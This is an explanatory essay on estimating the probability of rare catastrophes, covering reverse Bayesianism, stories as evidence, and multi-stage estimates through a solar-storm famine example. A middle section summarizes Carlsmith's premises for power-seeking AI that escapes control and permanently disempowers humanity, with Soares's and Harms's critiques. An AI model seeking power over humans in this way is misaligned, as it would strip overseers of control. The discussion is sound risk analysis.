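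Chloé de Canson (2024) replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that we can know a lot about a possibility without knowing what it is. Someone holding a wrapped book may be able to think only of novels and poetry, but if they know that the giver loves experimental literature, they have good reason to expect something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have been abandoned has reason to doubt the current ones. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands those no better than "some other theory", so the catch-all isn't the only hypothesis that is hard to understand.

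De Canson adds that anyone who can think "it's a novel" and "it's poetry" can already think "it's neither". On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, in which people learn to distinguish things they used to lump together. This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody can say anything about a catch-all, but it does little to help the listener estimate the probability of something as rare as the famine.

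Past surprises can sometimes supply a number. The economist Burkhard Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for estimating whether the next case will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. One of them is:

chance that the next case is new = (α × new kinds seen so far + θ) / (cases seen so far + θ)

The number θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects how much past novelties make them expect more. Suppose an engineer has records of 50 long blackouts with four kinds of cause. Setting α to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, under which the chance that the next blackout has a new kind of cause is 1/51, or about 2%. If α is 0.5 and θ is still 1, the chance is 3/51, or about 6%. So with the same records, the answer depends on how much novelty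 the engineer was inclined to expect.

Schipper mentions research on existential risk as a field that needs good rules for novelty. But the listener has no series of famines caused by technical failure to count, and most blackouts with a new cause would otherwise be ordinary blackouts. Steele and Stefánsson's rougher guidance is to expect gaps in your awareness in novel or very complex situations, especially if similar situations have surprised you before. Their prime example is radical technological change. This guidance is hard to follow because people don't know which possibilities they are missing. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out that if they did, they could move a little credence onto them.

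*A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) suggests raising the probability of a known event enough to cover unforeseen events with similar consequences. By that standard, the listener's estimate for famine by technical failure should always have included some probability for routes they couldn't name. If it did, the friend has only named one of those routes, and the estimate can stay where it was. But an off-hand estimate of one in a million probably included no such allowance.

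### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that works without a catch-all. They call it reverse Bayesianism, and the philosopher Richard Bradley later defended a version of it. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones should keep their ratios. If P is a credence before the change and P⁺ a credence after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

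P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a long blackout has begun, and the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that damaged transformers caused it and a 40% chance that a software fault did. They then realize that a lost time signal could also have caused it, and give that 10%. They split the other 90% between the first two causes in the same 3 to 2 ratio as before, so transformers get 54% and software gets 36%. Keeping the ratio is attractive because finding a third possible cause doesn't usually give us a reason to favour one of the first two over the other.

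The rule doesn't determine how large the new share should be. It allows the listener to give the lost time signal 1%, which lowers the known causes to 59.4% and 39.6%, or 50%, which lowers them to 30% and 20%. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) calls this a key limitation and adds an assumption to restrict the permitted revisions, but it still relies on knowledge of how probable the new events are. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the rule to cover discoveries that also rule out old possibilities. Neither paper helps a listener decide whether to give the friend's story 10% or one in a million.

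### When the ratios should change

The rule also fails in some simple cases. The philosopher Anna Mahtani describes two in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a live-in landlord. You hear singing from the shower and give the landlord and Bob a 50% probability each. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give 50% to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If all the old ratios have to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets a probability of zero. It is much more sensible to lower the probabilities for the landlord and Bob equally and let the probability of "a tenant" rise. If each possible singer gets a third, for example, "a tenant" goes from a half to two thirds.

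In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 50% each to heads, tails and the lion. You then learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The logical structure is the same as before, but now it would be silly to raise your credence in tails above 50%. Instead, some of your credence in the lion should move to Stonehenge.

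Your credences were the same in both cases before your awareness grew, so they can't explain why you should revise them differently. Mahtani attributes the difference to attitudes people already have towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would hardly be surprised to learn of another tenant in what looks like communal accommodation, but you would be astonished if the home belonged to two close friends who tell you everything and have never mentioned a tenant.

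The famine could follow either pattern, depending on where the listener's estimate came from. The 50% for tails comes from the coin's symmetry, so the number of possible engravings doesn't affect it. The 50% for "a tenant" came from going through the possible singers. If the listener had a well-supported limit on how long any technical failure could interrupt food supplies, the solar-storm route would have to fit within that limit, just as Stonehenge has to fit within the 50% for tails. If they had gone through the routes they could think of and found none that worked, a workable new route should raise their estimate.

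Suppose the listener thinks there is a 1% chance of a months-long blackout, and then gives 0.1% to one caused by a lost time signal. If they treat the estimate like the coin example, the total stays at 1% and the known causes fall to 0.9%. If they treat it like the tenant example, the total rises to about 1.1%. The listener's famine estimate seems closer to the tenant example, because they had no overall limit on the probability, only a belief that there was no way for a famine to happen.

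Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample in which thinking of a new possibility changes the relative probability of two old ones. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less probable relative to their simply being warm friends, though you have seen nothing new. The same could happen with the blackout. If the story made the listener realize how much a power network depends on software, software faults might seem more probable relative to damaged transformers, and 54% and 36% would be wrong.

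Defenders of the rule could say that in such cases awareness first grows with the ratios intact, and the person then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing in the second step would count as learning. They offer a restricted principle instead. The ratio between A and B stays the same if the new possibilities favour neither over the other, and if the person's credences in A and B, on the supposition that things are as they previously imagined, also stay the same. They admit that this isn't a substantive norm, since the conclusion follows logically from the conditions. The principle does help to identify cases where keeping the ratios is safe, but they doubt that any general rule exists for the rest.

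Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He took six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and applied them to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but for new possibilities, some place no constraint on the new credences, while others require a person whose possibilities have been divided into finer ones to keep all their old credences. He thinks the strict arguments work only while a person still sees the world through their prior, and that a new possibility can make them stop doing so. The effect is usually limited to related beliefs. Hearing about leftists may unsettle your opinions on Jan's politics, but it won't affect what you think about the number of white rhinos left in the wild.

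According to Pettigrew, people tend to abandon a credence when they realize they would have reached a different one if they had known of the possibility from the start. He means this as a description, not a rule, but the listener can still ask what estimate they would have given for the famine if they had always known that power and payments relied on the same time signal. If the answer is still one in a million, learning of the route is no reason to change the estimate.

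In Pettigrew's own counterexample, you give one third each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. If you know nothing about how common the four positions are, you might reasonably give each a quarter, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. But if a listener divided probability equally among the routes to a catastrophe, a friend could raise the probability of famine simply by splitting one route into several. The listener needs some reason to think the routes are comparable before giving them equal probability.

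Joe Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save reverse Bayesianism by splitting the task into two steps. A person first works out how their old and new possibilities correspond, and only then extends their credences to the new ones. Roussos argues that the rule can handle cases like Mahtani's if it is applied after the first step. He leaves open how people should match the possibilities, beyond proposing that they disturb their earlier reasoning as little as possible. The listener would therefore decide what "famine by technical failure" covered all along before working out where the solar storm belongs.

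### The story as evidence

A single conversation can both make a person aware of a new possibility and give them ordinary evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates these steps, and the listener should too. They should first ask how likely they would have thought the route if they had already had it in mind, ignoring how well the friend told the story. Then they can ask how far the story's existence should move that figure. If the story's quality has already influenced the starting figure, using it again as evidence counts it twice.

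Let H be the claim that failures can spread as they do in the sketch. Suppose the listener decides they would have given H a prior of 1 in 1,000, and that if H is true, the famine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening within 20 years. If we ignore other routes to the famine, its probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The friend hasn't watched a network fail. What the listener has observed is that somebody found a story this good, so the likelihood ratio is

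P(someone finds a story this good | H) / P(someone finds a story this good | not H)

The denominator of this fraction depends on how easily people find equally good stories about mechanisms that are not real. Suppose a clever person could find one for 90% of real mechanisms and 60% of unreal ones. The ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds on H from 1:999 to 1.5:999, or a probability of about 0.15%. Multiplying by the 1 in 1,000 chance of famine gives 1.5 in a million.

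Now suppose that hostile experts have tried to refute the story and failed. If half of the stories about real mechanisms survive such a review and only 2% of the others do, the ratio is 0.5/0.02, or 25. (This ratio already covers the finding of the story, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count that evidence twice.) The odds on H become 25 to 999, or a probability of about 2.4%, and the probability of the famine rises to about 24 in a million.

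| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H | Famine, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| A clever person has a good story | 1.5 | 0.15% | 1.5 |
| The story survived hostile expert review | 25 | 2.4% | 24 |
| The story failed that review | 0.51 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| H is certainly true | no limit | 100% | 1,000 |

These inputs are invented, but some of the conclusions apply generally. The ratio's numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 25 only if at most 4% of unreal hazards would yield a sketch this good. Someone who finds the sketch convincing has usually considered how well it fits a real danger. They also need to know how often a sketch of an unreal one would have convinced them.

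As the last row shows, even proof that failures can spread in this way would put the famine estimate no higher than 1 in 1,000, because a famine also depends on whether a storm comes and whether aid arrives. To justify an estimate of 10%, the listener would also have to change their mind about those later steps.

A review that could raise the estimate must also be able to lower it. With these numbers, the listener should expect the story to fail about 98% of the time, so the announcement of a review isn't a reason to take H more seriously. Failing the review would roughly halve the estimate, a much smaller change than passing would cause, because the listener already expected failure.

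### What makes a story stronger evidence

Independent discovery raises the ratio. If two people find the same mechanism separately, and each discovery has a ratio of 1.5, together they have a ratio of 2.25. Ten such discoveries would give about 58. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the discoveries are independent both when H is true and when it is false. If all ten people saw the same film, they could all have picked up the same false idea from it, so the last nine would add very little. The evidence would be stronger if a payments engineer found the mechanism while tracing a clock fault and a grid operator found it while investigating a near miss, because they started from different facts and neither was looking for a way to end civilization.

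Surviving criticism supports a story only if the critics would have caught a bad one. If reviewers approve every sound mechanism and half of the unsound ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, however distinguished they are. Reviewers need to know the systems concerned, have access to the relevant details and be willing to publish an unwelcome answer. A story that experts have never read has not survived criticism. Approval also counts for little if ten reviewers examined the story and the friend mentions only the one who was impressed.

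A sketch is also more useful if it makes predictions that could fail. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends experiments whose possible results have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses. The solar-storm sketch predicts that networks will sometimes lose their time signal, but people who think the networks would cope predict that as well. The friend could make the sketch more informative by predicting that a regional network cut off from the signal would start to shut down within a day. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of producing this shutdown if H is true and a 10% chance if H is false. Seeing the shutdown would multiply the odds on H by 8, and not seeing it would divide them by 4.5.

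The listener should consider the facts in the story separately. If the friend mentions that payment systems get their time from satellites, the listener can look this up, and the answer may matter more than how the story came about. But an accurate fact doesn't show that the rest of the story is true, since people can also use real facts in disasters they invent.

### What makes it weaker

A long search for any frightening story weakens the evidence. Suppose the friend tried 50 different routes to a famine, and a route that could never work still produces a convincing story 5% of the time. If none of the 50 could work, the chance of getting at least one convincing story is

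1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

So the friend would probably have had something alarming to tell even if none of the routes could work. Hearing a story therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.92, or about 1.08, as evidence that at least one of them could. If the friend had named one route in advance and tried only that, the ratio could have been as high as 20.

The story may still be evidence about its own route. Suppose at most one of the 50 routes could work, a route that works always produces a convincing story, and the friend picks at random from the convincing stories found. If the listener starts with a total probability of 1 in 1,000, spread evenly over the routes, each route starts at 1 in 50,000. The route in the story rises about twentyfold, to 1 in 2,500, but the total barely rises above 1 in 1,000, because the combined probability of the other 49 routes falls by most of what this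 one gains. A listener who knows nothing of the search may take the twentyfold rise to apply to famine in general.

Other people may have done the searching before the story reached the friend. If thousands of people think up disasters and only the most gripping stories get passed on, the listener hears one of the best out of thousands. Even if each inventor was sincere and tried only one idea, the listener still has to ask how good the best story would have been if none of the dangers were real.

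Inventing details to answer objections similarly weakens a single story as evidence. The listener objects that the networks must have backup clocks, and the friend answers that the storm destroys those too. The listener says that engineers could restart the grid by hand, and the friend adds that they can't get to work. If the friend can always invent another detail, the story would survive these objections whether or not H was true, so its survival has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Each new detail is also one more thing that has to happen for the story to come true. An answer is stronger evidence if it rests on something known before the objection, such as a record of backup clocks failing in an earlier storm.

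*Causal Persuasion* (2026) observes that one can explain any data by adding a hidden factor that influences everything else, as some conspiracy theories do. It also cites an experiment in which most participants gave a probability of 1 to whichever explanation fitted the data best, and few responded as Bayes' rule requires. A story adjusted after every objection tends to fit very well. The listener can ask how many other stories the friend tried first, and which objection, if any, would have made the friend give this one up.

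## Estimate the single scenario step by step

So far the listener has only guessed how likely the friend's route to famine is, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance that failures can spread as the sketch describes and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a famine follows if they can. Breaking the route into steps should produce a better estimate. The listener writes down the sketch's events in order, crosses out any the famine doesn't need, estimates the probability of each remaining event, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together.

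Crossing out unnecessary steps matters because each one lowers the product. The friend said that payments would stop as well as power, but if a blackout alone would stop the lorries, the loss of payments isn't a separate step. The missing backup clocks explain why the networks fail, so they belong inside that step. If the listener lists them separately and also gives "the networks fail" a low probability because backup clocks probably exist, the listener counts the same doubt twice. Five steps remain, again with invented numbers.

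| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far, per million |
|---|---|---|
| A solar storm disables the satellites within 20 years | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| The networks that rely on their signal fail | 0.3 | 15,000 |
| The outage lasts for months across continents | 0.02 | 300 |
| Food transport stops | 0.2 | 60 |
| The famine kills a billion people | 0.1 | 6 |

The friend's route therefore has a probability of 6 in a million. The third step is the narrowest, meaning it has the lowest probability given the steps before it. If the listener had used the chance that food transport stops in an ordinary year, say 1 in 10,000, instead of 0.2, the product would have been 3 in a billion, which is 2,000 times too low.

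### When one route is more probable than the whole outcome

The listener gave one in a million to famine by any technical route and now gives six in a million to one of those routes. That breaks the extension rule, so the listener has to raise the overall estimate to at least six in a million, lower the probabilities of the steps by a combined factor of six, or do some of each.

The choice depends on which figure has better support. The one in a million rested on an assumption the listener had never examined. The step probabilities are rough too, but each is about something definite the listener can look into, so it makes more sense to raise the overall estimate. If the one in a million had instead come from a careful study showing that local food stocks could feed nearly everyone through a long blackout, the listener should lower the 0.1, because the study would be evidence about the last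 step.

To keep the first estimate by changing only the narrowest step, the listener would have to lower that step from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300. Records of how quickly operators have restarted failed grids might justify that. But if the listener chose 1 in 300 only to preserve a total they picked off-hand, they have no reason to trust it more than 1 in 50.

### How far off the product could be

If the estimates for all five steps are too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 2^5, or 32, and the route's true probability is 192 in a million. If they are all too high by the same factor, the true probability is about 0.2 in a million. So modest errors in the steps can put the route's probability well above or well below the listener's first estimate, but nowhere near 10%, which is about 500 times the top of this range.

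Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each step is off by a factor of two and a coin toss decides the direction, the product is off by a factor of two in 62% of cases, eight in 31% and 32 in 6%. But the listener's errors probably share a cause. Someone who trusts engineers too much will tend to underestimate the chance that the networks fail, that the outage lasts and that the lorries stop.

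### What seeing a step happen does to the estimate

Suppose the storm comes and disables the satellites, and then the networks fail as well. Let S be the whole scenario and E the networks' failure, with all probabilities now taking the loss of the satellites as given. S can't happen without E, so

P(S | E) = P(S and E) / P(E) = P(S) / P(E)

The listener had put the loss of the satellites at 0.05, so when it happened, the scenario's probability rose by a factor of 20, from 6 in a million to 120 in a million. The listener had put E at 0.3, so its occurrence multiplies the probability by about 3.3, to 400 in a million, or 1 in 2,500. The figures for the remaining steps already assumed that the satellites and the networks would fail, so seeing them fail is no reason to raise those figures, even though a watching listener may well feel that the disaster is now likely.

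A larger increase needs further information. For example, the listener might learn that the storm also burned out transformers, which would make a long outage more probable. Or they might realize that they hadn't properly imagined the networks failing when they wrote down 0.02, in which case the old figure was a mistake.

The listener may also be able to settle a step before any disaster. If tests proved that the networks would certainly fail without the satellite signal, the 0.3 would become 1 and the route's probability would rise from 6 to 20 in a million. The least likely step has the most room to rise, so proof that any such failure would last for months would multiply the route's probability by 50, from 6 to 300 in a million.

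### The charge that many stages make anything look improbable

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed six stages Trump needed to pass and given him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Bettors on prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

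Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to argue that people shouldn't estimate probabilities by multiplying stages at all. One of his complaints is that people multiply the wrong numbers, because they judge the later stages without considering what the earlier ones would have taught them. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine how much a surprise would change their minds.

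The famine can show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the world's networks are fragile and a 75% chance that they are robust. Fragile networks fail without the satellite signal 90% of the time and robust ones 10% of the time, which averages out at the listener's 0.3. If the networks do fail, the chance that they were fragile rises from 25% to 75%. Now suppose that an outage has a 2.6% chance of lasting for months if the networks are fragile and 0.2% if they are robust. The right figure for the third step is then

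(0.75 × 0.026) + (0.25 × 0.002) = 0.02

The failure is itself evidence of fragility. A listener who forgets this will weight the two cases at 25% and 75%, get 0.008, and estimate the whole route at 2.4 in a million instead of 6 in a million.

Yudkowsky also complains that people leave out other ways to reach a stage, or treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. But Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a tidier statement of the charge, points out that Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which turned out to be unnecessary because Trump had enough delegates to avoid one.

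The remaining complaint is that people prefer middling probabilities. A sceptic could split the listener's 20% chance that food transport stops into four smaller steps: fuel pumps fail, hauliers run out of stored fuel, depots can't dispatch orders, and governments fail to commandeer lorries. If the listener cautiously gives each step 50%, the product is about 6%, less than a third of the original estimate, even though the listener has learned nothing new about food transport. To get back to 20%, the four steps would have to average about 67%. As more steps are added, each needs a higher probability, until the required figures start to look overconfident. Yudkowsky notes that the market's 74% for Trump required something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give such numbers.

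All three mistakes are real, but Silver's forecast is weak evidence that they are common. It is a single case that people remember because Trump won, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, though bettors in March 2016 could also see how Trump had won the earlier contests and who was still running against him, which Silver's figures could not have reflected.

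### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and had explained this in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics organization going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He had looked for alternative routes to revival and found none that added much, since he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, as opposed to scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1%. He also hadn't been looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

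Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising steps succeed, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He fixed this in a later version.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post explained why the first of these problems is so hard to fix. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and that success would also make scientists more likely to develop revival technology. Someone making the estimate would have to look for explanations like this at each of about 30 steps.

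Kaufman defended the general method by pointing out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. They estimate the share who complete each step and multiply the shares, which he said works much better than guessing the overall rate. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

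These examples are useful but easier to estimate than the famine. A business can measure how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, so its probabilities are already conditional. It also finds out within weeks whether the multiplied estimate was right. The listener has to imagine each condition and will probably never find out.

### Carlsmith's estimate for power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known use of the method for a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans with a realistic understanding of what power over humans would let them do. The feared scenario is that people build such systems, fail to control the systems'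 goals and permanently lose power to them. Carlsmith divided this scenario into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it and all with a deadline of 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
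| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

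He acknowledged that the figure was unstable. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The whole argument also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

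The rule for observed steps shows roughly how later events should change the 5% estimate. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's original figures and decides that the first two premises have come true should move to about 10%. If misaligned systems then caused a trillion dollars of damage, the estimate should rise to 38%, the product of the last two premises' probabilities.

Carlsmith knew the criticism of multi-stage estimates and repeated much of it. He warned that people may fail to update enough on earlier premises, and that longer lists tend to produce lower answers if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. But he added that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because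 he had tried to keep his figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Carlsmith also called the product a lower bound, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Still, he thought the premises captured most of his uncertainty and said he would feel much less worried if he learned that one was false.

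### Does the number of steps determine the answer?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and 5% lies between them. Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. He guessed that even he would get a lower number from the six-premise version, and he got 69%.

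In this small experiment, doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's answer, as he had predicted, but by only 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart on the same three premises. Most of their disagreement was about AI, such as how soon people will build powerful systems and how hard those systems are to control.

Soares had a better argument about which side has to list the steps. Carlsmith had also estimated the chance that people avoid catastrophe, but he treated any one of several things as enough for safety, so middling probabilities push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. Soares suggested listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. His example had three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance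 of survival is only 22.5%.

Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. In his view, some claims are real conjunctions and others aren't, and the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. Multiplying probabilities is right for the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. When a common cause links several steps, he would make it a separate premise. In Trump's case, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

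More recently, Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly criticized a blogger who put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger had named five ways for things to turn out well, with chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and multiplied the chances that each would fail. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he was conditioning on the failure of the other stages. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replied that saying you have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well. He also objected to falling back on general uncertainty at each stage. For example, someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels modest, ends up with a 63% chance of doom over the century.

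Harms's example shows that careless multiplication can make a catastrophe look too likely as well as too unlikely, depending on which outcome needs the long list of steps. He also pointed to routes that the five stages left out, including the deliberate misuse of AI that obeys its owners. The blogger had separately given that route 8%, three times his figure for the one he analysed in detail.

These criticisms don't seem a good reason to stop multiplying. The rule for conjunctions is correct, and anyone who refuses to use it still needs some other way to get a number. But the criticisms do suggest a way to test the estimate of 6 in a million. The listener could estimate in one go how likely food transport is to stop once the satellites are down, then compare the answer with the product of the three middle steps, 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.12%.

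They could also follow Soares and list what would have to go right. Suppose that restoring power within weeks requires spare parts, a way for operators to communicate and a successful restart, and that the listener gives each a 95% chance if the earlier ones are in place. These figures imply a 14% chance that the outage lasts for months, seven times the 2% in the listener's list. Either the 2% is too low, or operators could manage without one of the three, or each 95% should be above 99%. The listener needs to find out which before relying on the product. Even a correct product would leave out other ways the catastrophe could happen, because it covers only the friend's scenario.

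## Widen from one scenario to the cluster of related pathways

Suppose a physicist tells the listener that a solar storm could never disable enough satellites to matter. That rules out the friend's route and removes its 6 in a million. But the networks would still fail without their time signal, and a faulty software update or debris from a collision in orbit could also cut that signal off. Most of the case for worrying about a famine remains, because the physicist has refuted only a detail of the pitch.

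How much of the risk remains depends on how many other routes there are and how probable each one is. If only a storm could disable the satellites, the physicist's answer would rule out the whole danger. So a risk with one fragile route deserves less credence than a risk with ten separate routes that are each as probable. Even when the totals are equal, the estimate with many routes is less vulnerable to a single discovery. If the total is 10 in a million, one discovery can eliminate all of it when there is a single route, but only a tenth of it when ten unrelated routes contribute one in a million each.

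### Adding up the routes

If no two routes can happen together, their probabilities add, as they did for the three ways of throwing a 10 with two dice.

If the routes are independent, meaning that one of them happening doesn't change the probability of the others, it is easier to find the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

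Routes can also overlap and affect each other. In that case, the listener has to judge each route on the assumption that the ones before it on the list don't happen:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | not A and not B)

This formula always holds, and the rules for exclusive and independent routes are special cases of it. Two routes with a probability of 10% each give a total of 20% if they exclude each other, 19% if they are independent, and 10% if they are the same route described twice. The total is never higher than the sum of the routes' probabilities and, by the extension rule, never lower than the largest of them.

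For routes with probabilities of a few in a million, it hardly matters whether they are mutually exclusive or independent, because two independent ones have a negligible chance of both happening. Counting the same route twice matters much more. If the friend retells the story with the storm in winter instead of spring, or with the first blackout in Asia instead of Europe, the listener has no new route to add. The 0.05 for a storm, for example, already covered every season.

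### Where an extra route makes a difference

The listener gives the orbital debris a probability of 0.03 over the 20 years and the faulty update 0.02, and treats both as independent of the storm. The chance that at least one of the three disables the satellites is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097

Going from one trigger to three nearly doubles the probability of the first step, so the total rises from 6 to about 12 in a million. The total stays small because every route still has to pass through the same four later steps, which have a combined probability of only 0.00012. Even if the satellites were certain to fail, the total would be no more than 120 in a million.

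The narrowest step is the one where the outage lasts for months across continents. The listener gave it 0.02 thinking only of operators who can't restart the grid. An engineer adds that the uneven shutdown might wreck large transformers that take months to replace, or that bad time data might corrupt the control software so thoroughly that people have to rebuild it. If each of the three has a 0.02 chance of being the main cause of a months-long outage, the step rises to 0.06 and the total to about 35 in a million.

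| Step | Friend's route | With two more triggers | With two more causes of a long outage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellites fail within 20 years | 0.05 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| The networks that rely on their signal fail | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The outage lasts for months across continents | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Food transport stops | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The famine kills a billion people | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
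| Total, per million | 6 | 12 | 35 |

The total rises in proportion to each step, so an alternative that adds a given probability matters most where the existing figure is smallest. Another way for the networks to fail that added 0.02 would raise that step from 0.3 to 0.32 and the total by 7%. In the friend's original route, another cause of a long outage that added 0.02 would raise that step from 0.02 to 0.04 and double the total. A listener who wants to know whether the danger is bigger than it seemed should therefore look for alternatives at the least likely step. New ways of losing the satellites would change the estimate much less.

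This arithmetic double-counts if the original 0.02 already covered every cause of a long outage. In that case, naming three causes only splits the 0.02 between them. The table also uses the same probabilities for the later steps whichever trigger comes first, and these may be too high for the new triggers. Engineers might reverse a bad software update within days, but they couldn't quickly replace satellites destroyed by debris.

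### Testing whether the cluster is real

One test is to change the details of the story one at a time and see whether the famine still happens. The famine still happens if debris replaces the storm. It probably still happens if payments keep working, since lorries also need fuel pumps and depots with power. But if the outage lasts four days instead of four months, shops and warehouses have enough food to prevent a famine. So every pathway in the cluster depends on a long outage, but not necessarily on a storm.

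Writing the routes in rows also helps to show which steps they share. Doubt about a shared step applies to every route. All three triggers, for example, depend on networks being unable to cope without the satellite signal. If an inspection showed that good backup clocks were common and lowered the estimate for that step from 0.3 to 0.03, the total would fall from 35 to 3.5 in a million. Rejecting the storm would remove only one of the three triggers.

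A shared step can therefore be a good place for a defence. Backup clocks would protect against the storm, the debris and the bad update, even if nobody could prevent them. They wouldn't help with a long blackout that didn't involve the satellites. If such a blackout had a 0.03% chance of happening within 20 years, and the last two steps stayed the same, it would add 6 in a million, as much as the friend's whole story. The listener has no basis yet for a figure like that, so the estimate of 35 in a million covers only the routes that begin with the satellites. The estimate for famine from any technical failure must be at least as high.

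People who list ways a disaster could happen can easily neglect what might prevent it. According to the table, a months-long outage leads to the famine only 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). The listener could check this by listing what might prevent a famine after such an outage. Governments might move food without the usual systems, people might live on local stocks and harvests, or regions that still had power might send enough aid. Suppose the first fails with probability 0.4, the second with probability 0.3 if the first has failed, and the third with probability 0.2 if both have failed. The chance that all three fail is 2.4%, close to the original 2%.

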